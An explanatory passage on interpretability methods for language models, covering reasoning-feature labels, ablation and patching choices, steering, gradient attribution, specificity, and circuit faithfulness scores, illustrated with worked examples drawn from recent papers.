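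Galichin and colleagues compared R1's chains of thought with plain solutions to the same problems and picked ten words typical of the chains of thought. *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models* (Khamadeev and Galichin, 2025) gives "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" as examples of such words. The researchers then ranked features by their share of the dictionary's total activation near the ten words, minus their share elsewhere, favouring features that responded to many of the ten. They inspected the top 200 by hand and kept 46, which they interpreted as features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection. Amplifying some of these made the model write longer chains of thought and solve more problems. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where the score rose by four problems, from 53% to 67%.

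Ma and colleagues retested features of this kind in 2026, in 22 configurations of model, layer, data and ranking method. Two configurations used a dictionary from Galichin and colleagues at the same layer, but the candidates were the top 100 features by Cohen's d, so this was not a direct retest of the 46 features.

Ma and colleagues set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be active on reasoning and much less active on other text, stay inactive on other text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and keep its activation when a paraphrase changes the style but preserves the reasoning. The ranking by Cohen's d had already selected for the first condition, so the experiments tested the other two.

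#### Inserting tokens

Ma and colleagues chose the tokens and short phrases on which each feature had the highest average activation in reasoning text, and inserted them into 64-token pieces of web text in eight ways. Some methods put three tokens at the beginning, some scattered them or replaced existing words, and others inserted two- or three-word phrases. They compared 500 texts with insertions to 500 without, and classified each feature by the insertion method that had the strongest effect.

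| Class | Threshold | Share of candidates, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of 0.8 or more, p < 0.01 | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p < 0.01 | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p < 0.05 | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 10–55% |

The shares are for the 14 main configurations, in which the three token-driven classes together made up 45–90% of the candidates. They made up 43–96% in the supplementary configurations, which covered other models and ranking methods.

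Taking the best of eight methods exaggerates how sensitive a feature is to a typical insertion, but chance is an unlikely explanation, because with 500 texts in each group the standard error of d is only about 0.06. More importantly, a feature that responds to tokens can also respond to other things. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the insertions raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 measured on real reasoning. But a few very active features dominate the mean. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning, so for a more typical candidate the tokens account for perhaps a third of the difference.

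#### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues then examined up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration, 248 in the main experiments. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to guess what each feature detects and to write two kinds of counterexample. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it raised the feature's activation above half of its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase of real reasoning counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each kind and usually needed one or two. It classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature.

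One feature in Gemma 3 4B was active where a solution to a division problem began "First, I should consider the division itself". It was also active on instructions for checking car tyres that began "First, I need to determine". When Gemini reworded the division problem as "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind", the feature was no longer active. Gemini concluded that the feature detects a writer announcing the next step in the first person.

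The paraphrase is good evidence against the label "reasoning", since it keeps all the arithmetic. The text about tyres is weaker evidence, because working out which tyre is low takes some reasoning too. Other paraphrases seem to remove the reasoning. For another feature, a passage in which the writer thinks about how to answer a question on AI research was paraphrased as a plain statement about current trends. If the feature tracks deliberation, it should be inactive on that paraphrase. A few counterexamples also show only that a label has exceptions, not how common they are.

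#### Why sparsity might favour the cue

To explain why dictionaries would contain such features, Ma and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified model of reasoning text. They write the activation vector as

h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is a cue that is the same every time, such as the word "wait", and g is the varied content of the reasoning, spread evenly and at random over k − 1 other directions. The average squared length of g is 1. The dictionary is ideal and contains every one of these directions, all at right angles. Minimising squared error plus the L1 penalty then shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

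Take a = b = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that the cue and the content are equally strong overall and the cut-off is 0.2. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. If the content is spread over 100 directions, a typical coordinate is about 0.1, and most of them vanish. The theorem limits the expected share of the content's squared length that survives to

2φ(u)/u, with u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Here u = 2 and the limit is 5.4%. With 400 directions, u = 4 and the limit is below 0.01%. The cue keeps 64% of its squared length in both cases. This differs from absorption, which requires one concept to imply another.

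The theorem assumes, however, that the words are stable while the reasoning varies. If the neural network had a single stable direction for "I am working through a problem", that direction could serve as v₁, and sparsity would favour it just as strongly. So the theorem shows how a dictionary could miss reasoning that is spread over many directions, but whether reasoning is spread out this way is an empirical question. Ma and colleagues present their theoretical model as motivation for their experiments.

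#### What remains in dispute

The steering results do little to show whether the labels are right. Ma and colleagues amplified the top three candidate features in Gemma 3 12B, one at a time. On AIME, accuracy went from 26.7% to 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it went from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. They describe the changes as minimal in their abstract, which does not fit a fall to 13.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so that edit probably often left the model unable to give a usable answer. The gains that Galichin and colleagues report don't prove that their labels are right either, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" and then check its work.

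The strict definition can also reject labels that are mostly right. The "starts with S" feature would probably fail a comparable test because it misses "short", even though its label is right for most words. The result of 0 out of 248 could mean that no single feature tracks reasoning, or that hardly any feature could survive ten rounds of targeted counterexamples. A positive control, in which the same procedure is applied to features whose meaning is not in doubt, would help to distinguish these explanations. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be spread across many features, or that some features may respond to both the cue and the reasoning. Their results are strong evidence against the label "reasoning" for the individual features they tested, but much weaker evidence against the idea that a dictionary contains information about reasoning.

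The 2026 paper by Galichin and colleagues does not address the retest, but one of its findings needs explaining if the features respond to words alone. None of the 46 features had a close match in a dictionary trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the base model before reasoning training. After that dictionary was trained further on the base model's activations for R1's chains of thought, only 4% had one. The figure reached 60% when the dictionary was trained on both the reasoning text and the reasoning model. If the features merely detected words such as "wait", more of them should have had a match once the base model's dictionary was trained on the reasoning text.

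The finding does not rule out that the features respond to word cues, though. Training in reasoning teaches a model when to write "wait", which may change how it represents the word. The comparison also counts two features as a match only if the cosine similarity of their directions is at least 0.7, so it would miss a feature whose direction had rotated past that threshold during training, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge. Running the insertion and paraphrase tests on the 46 features would be more direct. Without those results, the evidence best supports a narrow label, "active around certain words in a reasoning model's chains of thought".

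## Measuring a feature's effect by ablation, patching and steering

Even a correct label only describes when a feature is active. To find out how the feature affects the model's output, a researcher has to change its activation and measure the result.

### The indirect effect

Marks and colleagues measure the result of such a change as an indirect effect. Let x be a text, m the metric, a the activation of one feature on that text, and a′ a replacement value. Then

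IE = m(x with a set to a′) − m(x).

The researcher runs the model on x and records m, then runs it on x again, setting the feature to a′ at its layer and letting the later layers run as usual. If m is −2.0 after "The teacher" and rises to 0.5 when the plural-noun feature is set to the value it has after "The teachers", the indirect effect is the change in m, 2.5.

Changing the noun itself would raise m to 2.0, a total effect of 4.0, which includes every route from the noun to the verb. A feature's indirect effect includes only the part that passes through that feature. The indirect effects of several features need not add up to the total effect. In the earlier model where m depends on the larger of two features, removing either one alone leaves m unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 4.

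Researchers usually average the effect over many texts. The spread matters too, because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Researchers also have to decide how to handle the position of the edit. For openings of the same form, Marks and colleagues treat a feature at the noun and the same feature at the next word as separate items. For free text, they add up a feature's effects at all positions before averaging.

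### Editing a feature without discarding the error

The autoencoder, not the language model, computes a feature's activation, so anyone who wants to "set" a feature has to translate the change back into the model's activation vector. In compact notation, the earlier decomposition of that vector is h = b + Dz + e, where z lists the feature activations, D is the matrix of feature directions, b is the decoder's constant and e is the reconstruction error. To move the features from z to z′, Lamsiyah and colleagues give the edit

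h′ = b + Dz′ + e = h + D(z′ − z).

For a single feature, this adds the feature's direction multiplied by the change in its activation, and leaves the rest of the vector alone.

Some experiments instead replace h with the edited reconstruction, b + Dz′. This also discards e, so the measured effect combines the feature edit with the loss of e. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the vector after "The teachers" was (2.8, 0.95), the plural feature was 2, and the error was (0.1, 0.05). Setting the plural feature to zero gives (0.8, 0.95) with the first method and (0.7, 0.9) with the second. If m is the first coordinate, the measured effects are −2.0 and −2.1. The singular-noun feature is already at zero here, so setting it to zero should change nothing. With the first method, nothing changes, but with the second, m falls by 0.1, so an inactive feature appears to have an effect.

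In real models the second change can be large. When Marks and colleagues replaced residual-stream activations in Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, without editing any feature, the model's loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer. This means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.8. A disturbance of that size could easily hide the effect of a single feature.

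Another remedy is to run both the edited and the unedited text through the autoencoder and compare the two, as Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) do in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. The damage from reconstruction cancels out if its effect and the feature's effect simply add, but the experiment still measures the feature's effect in a damaged model.

Keeping the error e also has a drawback, because any information about number that it contains survives the ablation. Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn that the edited activation vector may still be one that the model would never produce by itself. They recommend several controls, including a null edit, in which z′ equals z. With the error kept, a null edit must leave m unchanged, so it is a quick test for mistakes in the code.

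### Choosing the replacement value

The formula leaves open what a′ should be. The common choices answer different questions.

| Replacement value | Question | Reason to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the feature is absent? | It needs no other texts |
| Average over a set of texts (mean ablation) | What happens if the feature no longer distinguishes this text from the others? | It keeps the feature at its usual level |
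| Value from a randomly chosen text (resample ablation) | The same | It uses only values that really occur |
| Value from a matched text (patching) | What happens if one chosen property changes? | It holds the other properties fixed |

Zero is the simplest replacement value and the most criticised. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of how consistent circuits are, calls zero an arbitrary value for a model's components because there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, may never output exactly zero during training. The objection is weaker for a feature from a sparse autoencoder, because the feature is zero on most texts and the later layers have often worked without it. But on a narrow task, the same feature may be active on every input.

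The choice can matter a lot. Suppose m is the sum of two features, A and B, each with weight 1, plus terms that stay the same.

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation on this text | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average over the task | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Drop in m under zero ablation | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Drop in m under mean ablation | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Feature A ranks first under zero ablation, but feature B ranks first by a wide margin under mean ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, explains why. A component's output is its average plus a deviation that depends on the text. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. For example, A might be active on every noun and always favour "are" a little, while B is active only on plural nouns.

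Both rankings are correct. Without A, m would fall by 2.0 on this text, so a claim about which features the model's output depends on should include A. But A hardly varies within the task, so it can't explain why the model ranks "are" above "is" after one noun and below it after another. A claim about grammatical number should therefore use the ranking by mean ablation.

Mean ablation can also hide a real effect. Suppose one opening in five has a plural noun, and B is 1.0 on those openings and 0 on the others, so its average is 0.2. Mean ablation lowers m by 0.8 on the plural openings and raises it by 0.2 on the singular ones. These changes average to zero across the task, even though B tracks number perfectly. The researcher can avoid this by counting any shift towards the wrong verb as a loss, which gives an average loss of 0.32.

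Here B never takes its average value, 0.2, on real text. If a later neuron responds only when B is above 0.5, replacing B with its average has the same effect as setting it to zero. In another task, an average of 0.6 would have the same effect as a plural. Resampling avoids such in-between values by copying B from another text, but the results vary from draw to draw, so the researcher has to average over many draws.

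#### When zero and mean ablation disagree

A 2026 experiment on Gemma 2 2B produced a disagreement of this kind. It tested which attention head drives a feature in the same layer that is active on the second occurrence of a repeated word. The texts were 2,000 artificial sequences in which a pair of tokens appears and the first token later appears again. Setting head 3 to zero cut the feature's activation by 57%, far more than for any other head with reported figures. Under mean ablation, removing head 3 raised the activation by 7%, and the largest change was a 14% rise from removing head 2. Zero ablation therefore suggested that head 3 drives the feature, while mean ablation suggested, if anything, that head 2 suppresses it.

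The result for head 3 may have come only from the unnatural value zero, or head 3 may push the feature up by a similar amount on every repetition. In the second case, mean ablation would leave the push in place, because the averages came from the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition. Head 3 would then resemble feature A in the table. An average over texts without repetitions would help to separate the two explanations.

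*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compared the methods more broadly, on GPT-2 small. It used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". The paper also introduces optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant that least damages the model's predictions. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 18% of that under resampling. Since the best constant, like zero, carries no information about the prompt, most of the loss under zero ablation must come from the disruption that the zero value causes rather than from missing information.

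The paper also ranked the components by patching, using prompts that contained different names, and compared this ranking with the one from each ablation method. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

The methods sometimes agree. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), zero ablation, mean ablation and swaps between prompts all ranked the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small as the most important component for recalling facts. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that three replacement values gave results within seven percentage points of each other when the experiment removed the important components, but differed by thirty points when it removed everything else. Running at least two methods is worthwhile because researchers can't tell in advance whether they will agree. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation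 Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often don't state the replacement value, the metric or the reference texts, although all three affect the result.

### Patching in both directions

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a text chosen for the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose two similar texts that differ in one relevant respect, such as "The teachers" and "The teacher".
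2. Run the model on the first text and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the second text, overwriting the chosen feature with its saved value.
4. Record how far m has moved from its value on the second text towards its value on the first.

The researcher can patch in either direction between the "clean" text, which shows the behaviour, and the "corrupted" text, which does not. Copying a feature's clean value into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether the feature is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying its corrupted value into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the behaviour breaks without the clean value. A feature can pass one test and fail the other, as in the earlier max and min models.

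For denoising, it helps to state the result as a share of the gap between the two texts:

(m after patching − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted).

In the first example above, the plural feature restores 2.5 of 4.0, or about 63%.

A feature can score high even if the model works out the answer elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Denoising the neuron restores the answer completely, because its saved value from the clean run already reflects what the head did. Denoising only the head fails if "Peace" is still corrupted. Noising finds every part of the circuit, since disturbing any of them breaks the answer. In the agreement example, a late feature that only promotes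 "are" would restore m on its own, even though the model had worked out the noun's number several layers earlier.

A related technique, path patching, lets a patch affect only one chosen later component. This tests whether the early plural feature acts on the late "are" feature directly or through something in between.

The choice of the second text determines what a patching experiment can find. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest several second texts. "The Louvre is in" picks out components that process the landmark, while an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that represent the language. Patching misses components that respond the same way to both texts, even if they strongly affect the output. For example, patching between "The teachers" and "The teacher" would miss a feature indicating that a verb comes next, though zero ablation might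 detect it. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching because it isolates one difference and tends to keep the activations closer to normal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, reserves zero ablation for cases where no contrasting pair exists.

Some experiments corrupt the text by adding random noise to its token vectors, which removes the need for a second text. The results depend heavily on the amount of noise. With slightly less than usual, the model can still give the right answer, leaving nothing for a patch to restore. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the corruption method and the metric can both change the conclusions. It recommends replacing key words with similar ones, and suggests that certain corruptions may make the results unreliable by pushing the model into unusual states.

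### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction v to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv. This is the same as the error-preserving edit with the feature's activation raised by α. Steering tests whether the direction can shift the output in a particular way, and it works even on texts where the feature is inactive and ablation would have no effect. Researchers can also vary α and measure how much m changes. If m rises by 0.3 for each unit of α, they can compare that slope with the slopes of other features.

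The main difficulty is choosing the size of α. A small push may have no measurable effect, while a large one can take the model far outside its normal range. In a pilot run on film reviews, Xie and Al-Moubayed tried 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 times the typical activation of active features. They kept the smallest push that changed a sentiment classifier's probability by at least 0.02 on average without moving it close to 0 or 1 for more than a quarter of the examples. They then scaled the push for each feature, since an increase of 1 is large for a feature that averages 0.5 and small for one that averages 20.

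A researcher can also steer a feature both up and down. If equal small steps in each direction change m by opposite amounts, the effect is roughly linear in that range, and its slope is the difference between the two values of m divided by the difference between the two steering strengths. Testing several strengths is more informative than testing one, because a feature may have a steady effect up to its natural maximum and an erratic one beyond it. Even a steady effect is evidence only that steering the feature can control m.

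### Gradient shortcuts and where they err

Measuring every feature in a dictionary of 16,384 on 1,000 texts would take over 16 million edited runs. Attribution patching replaces them with an estimate from calculus:

IE ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a′ − a).

A backward pass, the computation that training uses to adjust a network's weights, gives the slopes for all features at once. For each pair of texts, the method needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

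The estimate assumes that the slope is constant from a to a′. Suppose m = 4 · min(a, 1) − 2, so that increasing a beyond 1 does not change m. On a text where a = 2, m is 2. Setting a to zero lowers m to −2, a true effect of −4, but the slope at a = 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. When a instead goes from 0 to 2, the starting slope is 4, so the method predicts a rise of 8, twice the true rise.

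Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the slope over several points between a and a′. In the example, the slope is 0 over half of the path and 4 over the other half, so the average is 2. Multiplying this by the change of −2 gives the correct effect, −4. Marks and colleagues use ten steps. They compared both methods with exact effects on 30 agreement sentences and found that attribution patching was generally accurate but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients were considerably better there.

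Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested how well such estimates predict real interventions in four language models, with the error term kept. Among single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91–97% of cases. A linear probe, which uses only how a feature's activation varies with the output, was correct in 17–35%. The probe used only the last position of each text, so it predicted exactly zero for features that are never active there, and Guo and colleagues counted those zeros as wrong. Its low score therefore does not mean that it usually predicted the opposite sign.

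They picked one example afterwards as an illustration. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that an observational method had ranked first barely changed this probability, although the edit was four times as large as the one for the feature ranked 23rd. Ablating the 23rd feature raised the probability to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering it. In both cases, a gradient estimate was close to the measured effect.

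The accuracy of a gradient estimate depends on the size of the edit. When steering by a quarter of a standard deviation, the estimate matched the true effect almost perfectly. For pushes equal to the feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the true effect differed from the estimate by more than half of the estimate's size in most cases. The type of edit also matters. According to *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient methods that did well at finding important components for patching did much worse when the experiment set components to zero.

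Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attribution scores were only weakly related to the effects of steering. They trained a small classifier to predict sentiment from the features of GPT-2 small, and scored each feature with three attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. The methods agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the effect of steering each feature on GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". The correlations were 0.20 to 0.28 for the size of the effect and slightly below zero for its direction.

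This does not contradict the results of Guo and colleagues, because the two studies took gradients of different things. Xie and Al-Moubayed's scores explain the classifier, which may use the features quite differently from GPT-2, whereas attribution patching takes the gradient of a metric on the language model's own output. An attribution score is a useful shortcut only if it explains the same output that the experiment will measure. Even then, the features that matter for a claim need to be tested with real interventions.

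### Specificity

An ablation may lower m simply because it damages the model in general. Specificity helps check for this by comparing a feature's effect on its intended target with its effect on everything else, usually as a ratio. If ablating a plural-noun feature shifts the choice of verb by 2.0 and unrelated predictions by 0.1 on average, its specificity is 20. A ratio near 1 means the feature affects its target about as much as it affects everything else.

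Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, used such a ratio on two networks trained on the gene activity of single cells. One, Geneformer, takes a cell as a list of its genes, ordered by activity, much as a language model takes a sentence as a list of words. Kendiukhov labelled features using databases of gene functions and chose 50 richly labelled features from layer 11. He set each feature's activation to zero in 200 cells and compared the change in the output scores for genes that fit the label with the change for all other genes. The median ratio was 2.36. The ratio exceeded 2 for 30 of the 50 features, including six for which it exceeded 10.

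For the other network, scGPT, the median over 50 features was 0.98, and no feature exceeded 2. This provides little evidence about scGPT, because the experiment had not stored the cells' real gene activity and used a value of 1.0 for every gene instead. Kendiukhov attributes the weak result to these substitute values.

The Geneformer figure also warrants caution. The experiment replaced the whole activation vector with the edited reconstruction, which dropped the error term, and the autoencoder at that layer explains only 82% of the variance. Unless the comparison run used the same reconstruction, the changes mix the feature's effect with the effect of losing the other 18%. Part of the specificity also follows from the design. Each feature's label came from the 20 genes on which it is most active. Zeroing the feature changes the vector most on those genes, so the output would tend to change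 most there anyway.

The ratio can be misleading, because a very high value may reflect a tiny denominator more than a strong effect. The top feature scored 114.5, with an average change of −0.208 on its target genes and 0.002 on the others. Another feature changed its targets by −2.799, over thirteen times as much, but scored only 7.6 because it also changed the other genes by −0.367. Kendiukhov also averaged the changes before taking the absolute value, so large increases and decreases among the other genes could cancel and make a disruptive feature look precise. Averaging the absolute changes prevents this, and reporting the numerator and denominator lets readers see why a ratio is high.

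Specific effects do not show that a model has learned causal relations between genes, either. Kendiukhov also used data from cells in which biologists had suppressed a single gene. Of the suppressed genes, 48 control the activity of other genes and have known targets listed in databases. Suppressing the gene produced a response in features linked to its targets for only three of the 48.

### Features that match a direction but stay inactive

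Before measuring a feature's effect, it helps to check that the feature is active when its concept is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) showed why in a toy network whose true features are known. The network compresses 32 features into eight numbers and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained autoencoders on these numbers and matched each of the 22 features to the dictionary direction with the highest cosine similarity, ignoring its sign. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones.) He then ablated and steered the matches.

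One of the two dictionaries was good, and Bal chose the other because it was weak. In the weak dictionary, 17 of the 22 matches were causally inert under ablation, because the matched feature was never active when the true feature appeared alone. In the good one, two were inert. According to the abstract, all 17 had met the usual standard for a match, a similarity of at least 0.90, but according to the body of the paper, only one had. In a later run with tighter control of randomness, 18 matches in the weak dictionary met the standard, and three of those were inert. In the good dictionary, all 22 met it, and two were inert. For this small network, 9–17% is therefore a fairer estimate of the share of matches that are inert than the abstract's 77%.

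The five inert matches in the later run still had high similarities, from 0.986 to 0.9998. Each involved two true features that point in opposite directions, like the plural and singular nouns in the earlier example. The dictionary had learned one direction for both. Since an autoencoder's activations cannot be negative, the shared feature was active for one and stayed at zero for the other. If the agreement dictionary had only a plural-noun direction, that direction would match the singular-noun direction perfectly apart from the sign, and ablating it after "The teacher" would do nothing.

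Steering gave the opposite result. When Bal added a negative multiple of the shared direction, the inert member's output rose, with specificities between 143 and 310. The direction was very effective for controlling that feature, even though it was useless for detecting it. The sign of the multiple is essential. An early version of Bal's code always added a positive multiple, and the measured effect for such a match was exactly zero.

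Bal also tried the method on a published dictionary for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by hand-written prompts. The true directions in a real model are unknown, so he estimated each one from the difference in average activation between prompts with and without the concept, and lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Seven concepts met this threshold, but for one of them the matched feature was never active. The median specificity under ablation was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34, which is too wide to establish whether a typical match affected its own concept more than the others.

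## Testing whether the small set is sufficient and necessary

Researchers need to test a set of features as a whole, because the features' individual effects may not sum to their combined effect. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when researchers ablate everything outside the set, and completeness is the extent to which the behaviour disappears when they ablate the set itself.

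### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full model, C the proposed set and ∅ the empty set. Let m(C) be the average of the metric after the researcher ablates everything outside C. Here a higher m always favours the correct verb, whether singular or plural. Faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

The same formula, applied to everything except C, gives the score of the complement. The ideal is 1 for the set and 0 for its complement. With some made-up values of m:

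| What stays intact | Average m | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (M) | 3.0 | 1 |
| Nothing (∅) | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only the set (C) | 2.3 | 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75 |
| Everything except the set | 0.9 | 0.7 / 2.8 = 0.25 |

The set alone preserves 75% of the behaviour. Ablating it leaves 25%, so completeness, measured as the share that disappears, is also 75%. The formula subtracts m(∅) because a model with every feature set to its average still encodes that a verb comes next, and may score the correct verb slightly higher. Without the subtraction, the empty set would score 0.2 / 3.0, or 7%.

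The two scores need not add up to 1. In the earlier model m = 4 · max(a, b) − 2, if each ablated feature is set to its value after a singular noun, either feature alone keeps m at 2 on the plural openings, so the set {a} and its complement both score 1. If the model used min instead of max, both would score 0.

A third criterion, minimality, requires that the set contain no unnecessary members. Removing each member in turn can test this, except when members duplicate each other, as a and b do in the max model. Wang and colleagues introduced all three criteria in 2023, in a study of how GPT-2 small completes prompts like the earlier one about Mary, John and the apple.

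A member passes their minimality test if removing it matters once some group of other members has been removed. Once b is gone, removing a lowers m from 2 to −2, so a passes. Their completeness test removes the same group from the set and from the full model, and checks that the two still behave alike. The set {a} fails, because without a the set gives −2 and the full model still gives 2. As *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* points out, these two tests require a search over possible circuits, whereas faithfulness is a single measurement. The search can be large, since even twenty features have about a million subsets.

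### Why a curve is better than one score

Because larger sets tend to look more faithful, researchers rank the features by their effects, add them to the set in that order, and plot faithfulness at each size. Two invented cases show what a single point can hide:

| Features in the set | Faithfulness, case A | Faithfulness, case B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

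With 100 features, both cases recover the same three quarters of the behaviour. But in case A ten features account for most of the recovery, and going from 100 to 1,000 features recovers almost none of the missing quarter. In case B the behaviour is spread over hundreds of features, so "a handful of features explains it" is false. The curve can also fall as the set grows, since an added feature may counteract the behaviour, so a researcher who reports only one set size could have picked one where the curve peaks.

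### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues applied this test to sparse-autoencoder features. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as each activation vector has coordinates. They treated every feature and every error term, at each token position, as a node in one large graph. Using integrated gradients, they estimated each node's indirect effect on the choice of verb and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. They selected the connections between nodes in a similar way. Lowering the threshold produces larger circuits, which provide the points along the curve.

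The behaviour was subject–verb agreement in four kinds of sentence:

| Structure | Example opening | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | is / are |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

Each sentence opening had a partner that differed only in whether its subject was singular or plural. Marks and colleagues scored the circuits on openings not used to find them, and replaced each ablated node's activation with its average at that position in the sentence.

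Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits built from neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half of it. (The size of this gap is in dispute, since Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.) The complement scores showed a similar gap. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error terms left in place, while the same result required ablating hundreds of neurons.

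The figure of 100 nodes includes error terms, each of which is a whole vector, whereas a feature contributes one number. Marks and colleagues say this makes the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also plotted curves without the errors. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. The result therefore does not show that fewer than 100 readable features are enough.

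The scores also start at layer 2, which leaves the earliest layers intact. Nodes there mostly respond to specific words, so a circuit found on sentences about athletes wouldn't be expected to include the nodes for "secretaries". Starting at layer 2 is sensible for a claim about grammar, but it means the circuit doesn't cover how the model determines whether a word is singular or plural.

Finally, the circuit that people inspected was much less faithful than the headline result. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues set a high threshold for including nodes in the circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. This left 86 nodes with a faithfulness of 0.21, so by their own measure nearly four-fifths of the behaviour lies outside the circuit. They described two pathways in it. In one, features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs. In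 the other, features that detect the boundary of the clause help carry that number to the end of the clause. They found much the same nodes at work across prepositional phrases, which is some evidence that the description holds for more than one sentence type.

In a separate experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A person then read the labels of the features in the classifier's circuit, and the researchers ablated the features that seemed irrelevant to the profession. On balanced data, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. After retraining, accuracy reached 93.1%, matching a classifier trained on balanced data. So the ablated features carried most of the gender information the classifier used, and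 their labels were good enough for a person to find them. The experiment doesn't test whether the remaining features explain how the classifier recognises a profession.

### How the score depends on the method

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any such score.

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Units of the circuit | Layers, attention heads, neurons or features |
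| What to ablate | A unit's whole output (a node), one connection (an edge), or a complete path from input to output (a branch) |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or a value from another text |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those outside the circuit |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in a clean run, or restore it in a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

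They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Some of the differences matter more than they appear to. For example, ablating everything outside the circuit in a clean run ensures that information about the text can only flow through the circuit, whereas restoring the circuit in a corrupted run lets the restored signal spread through connections outside it.

To see how much this matters, Miller and colleagues rescored the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found for completing "Mary gave the apple to". They measured the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong names, as a percentage of the full model's difference. They did not subtract a score for the empty set. Wang and colleagues had originally got 87% by ablating whole attention heads, although they had described their circuit as a set of connections. When Miller and colleagues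 instead ablated connections at the specified token positions, which most closely matches the original claim, the median rose well above 100%.

A score above 100% means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. A score of 130% is as much a mismatch as one of 70%, because the ablation has removed a part of the computation that reduced the model's preference for that name.

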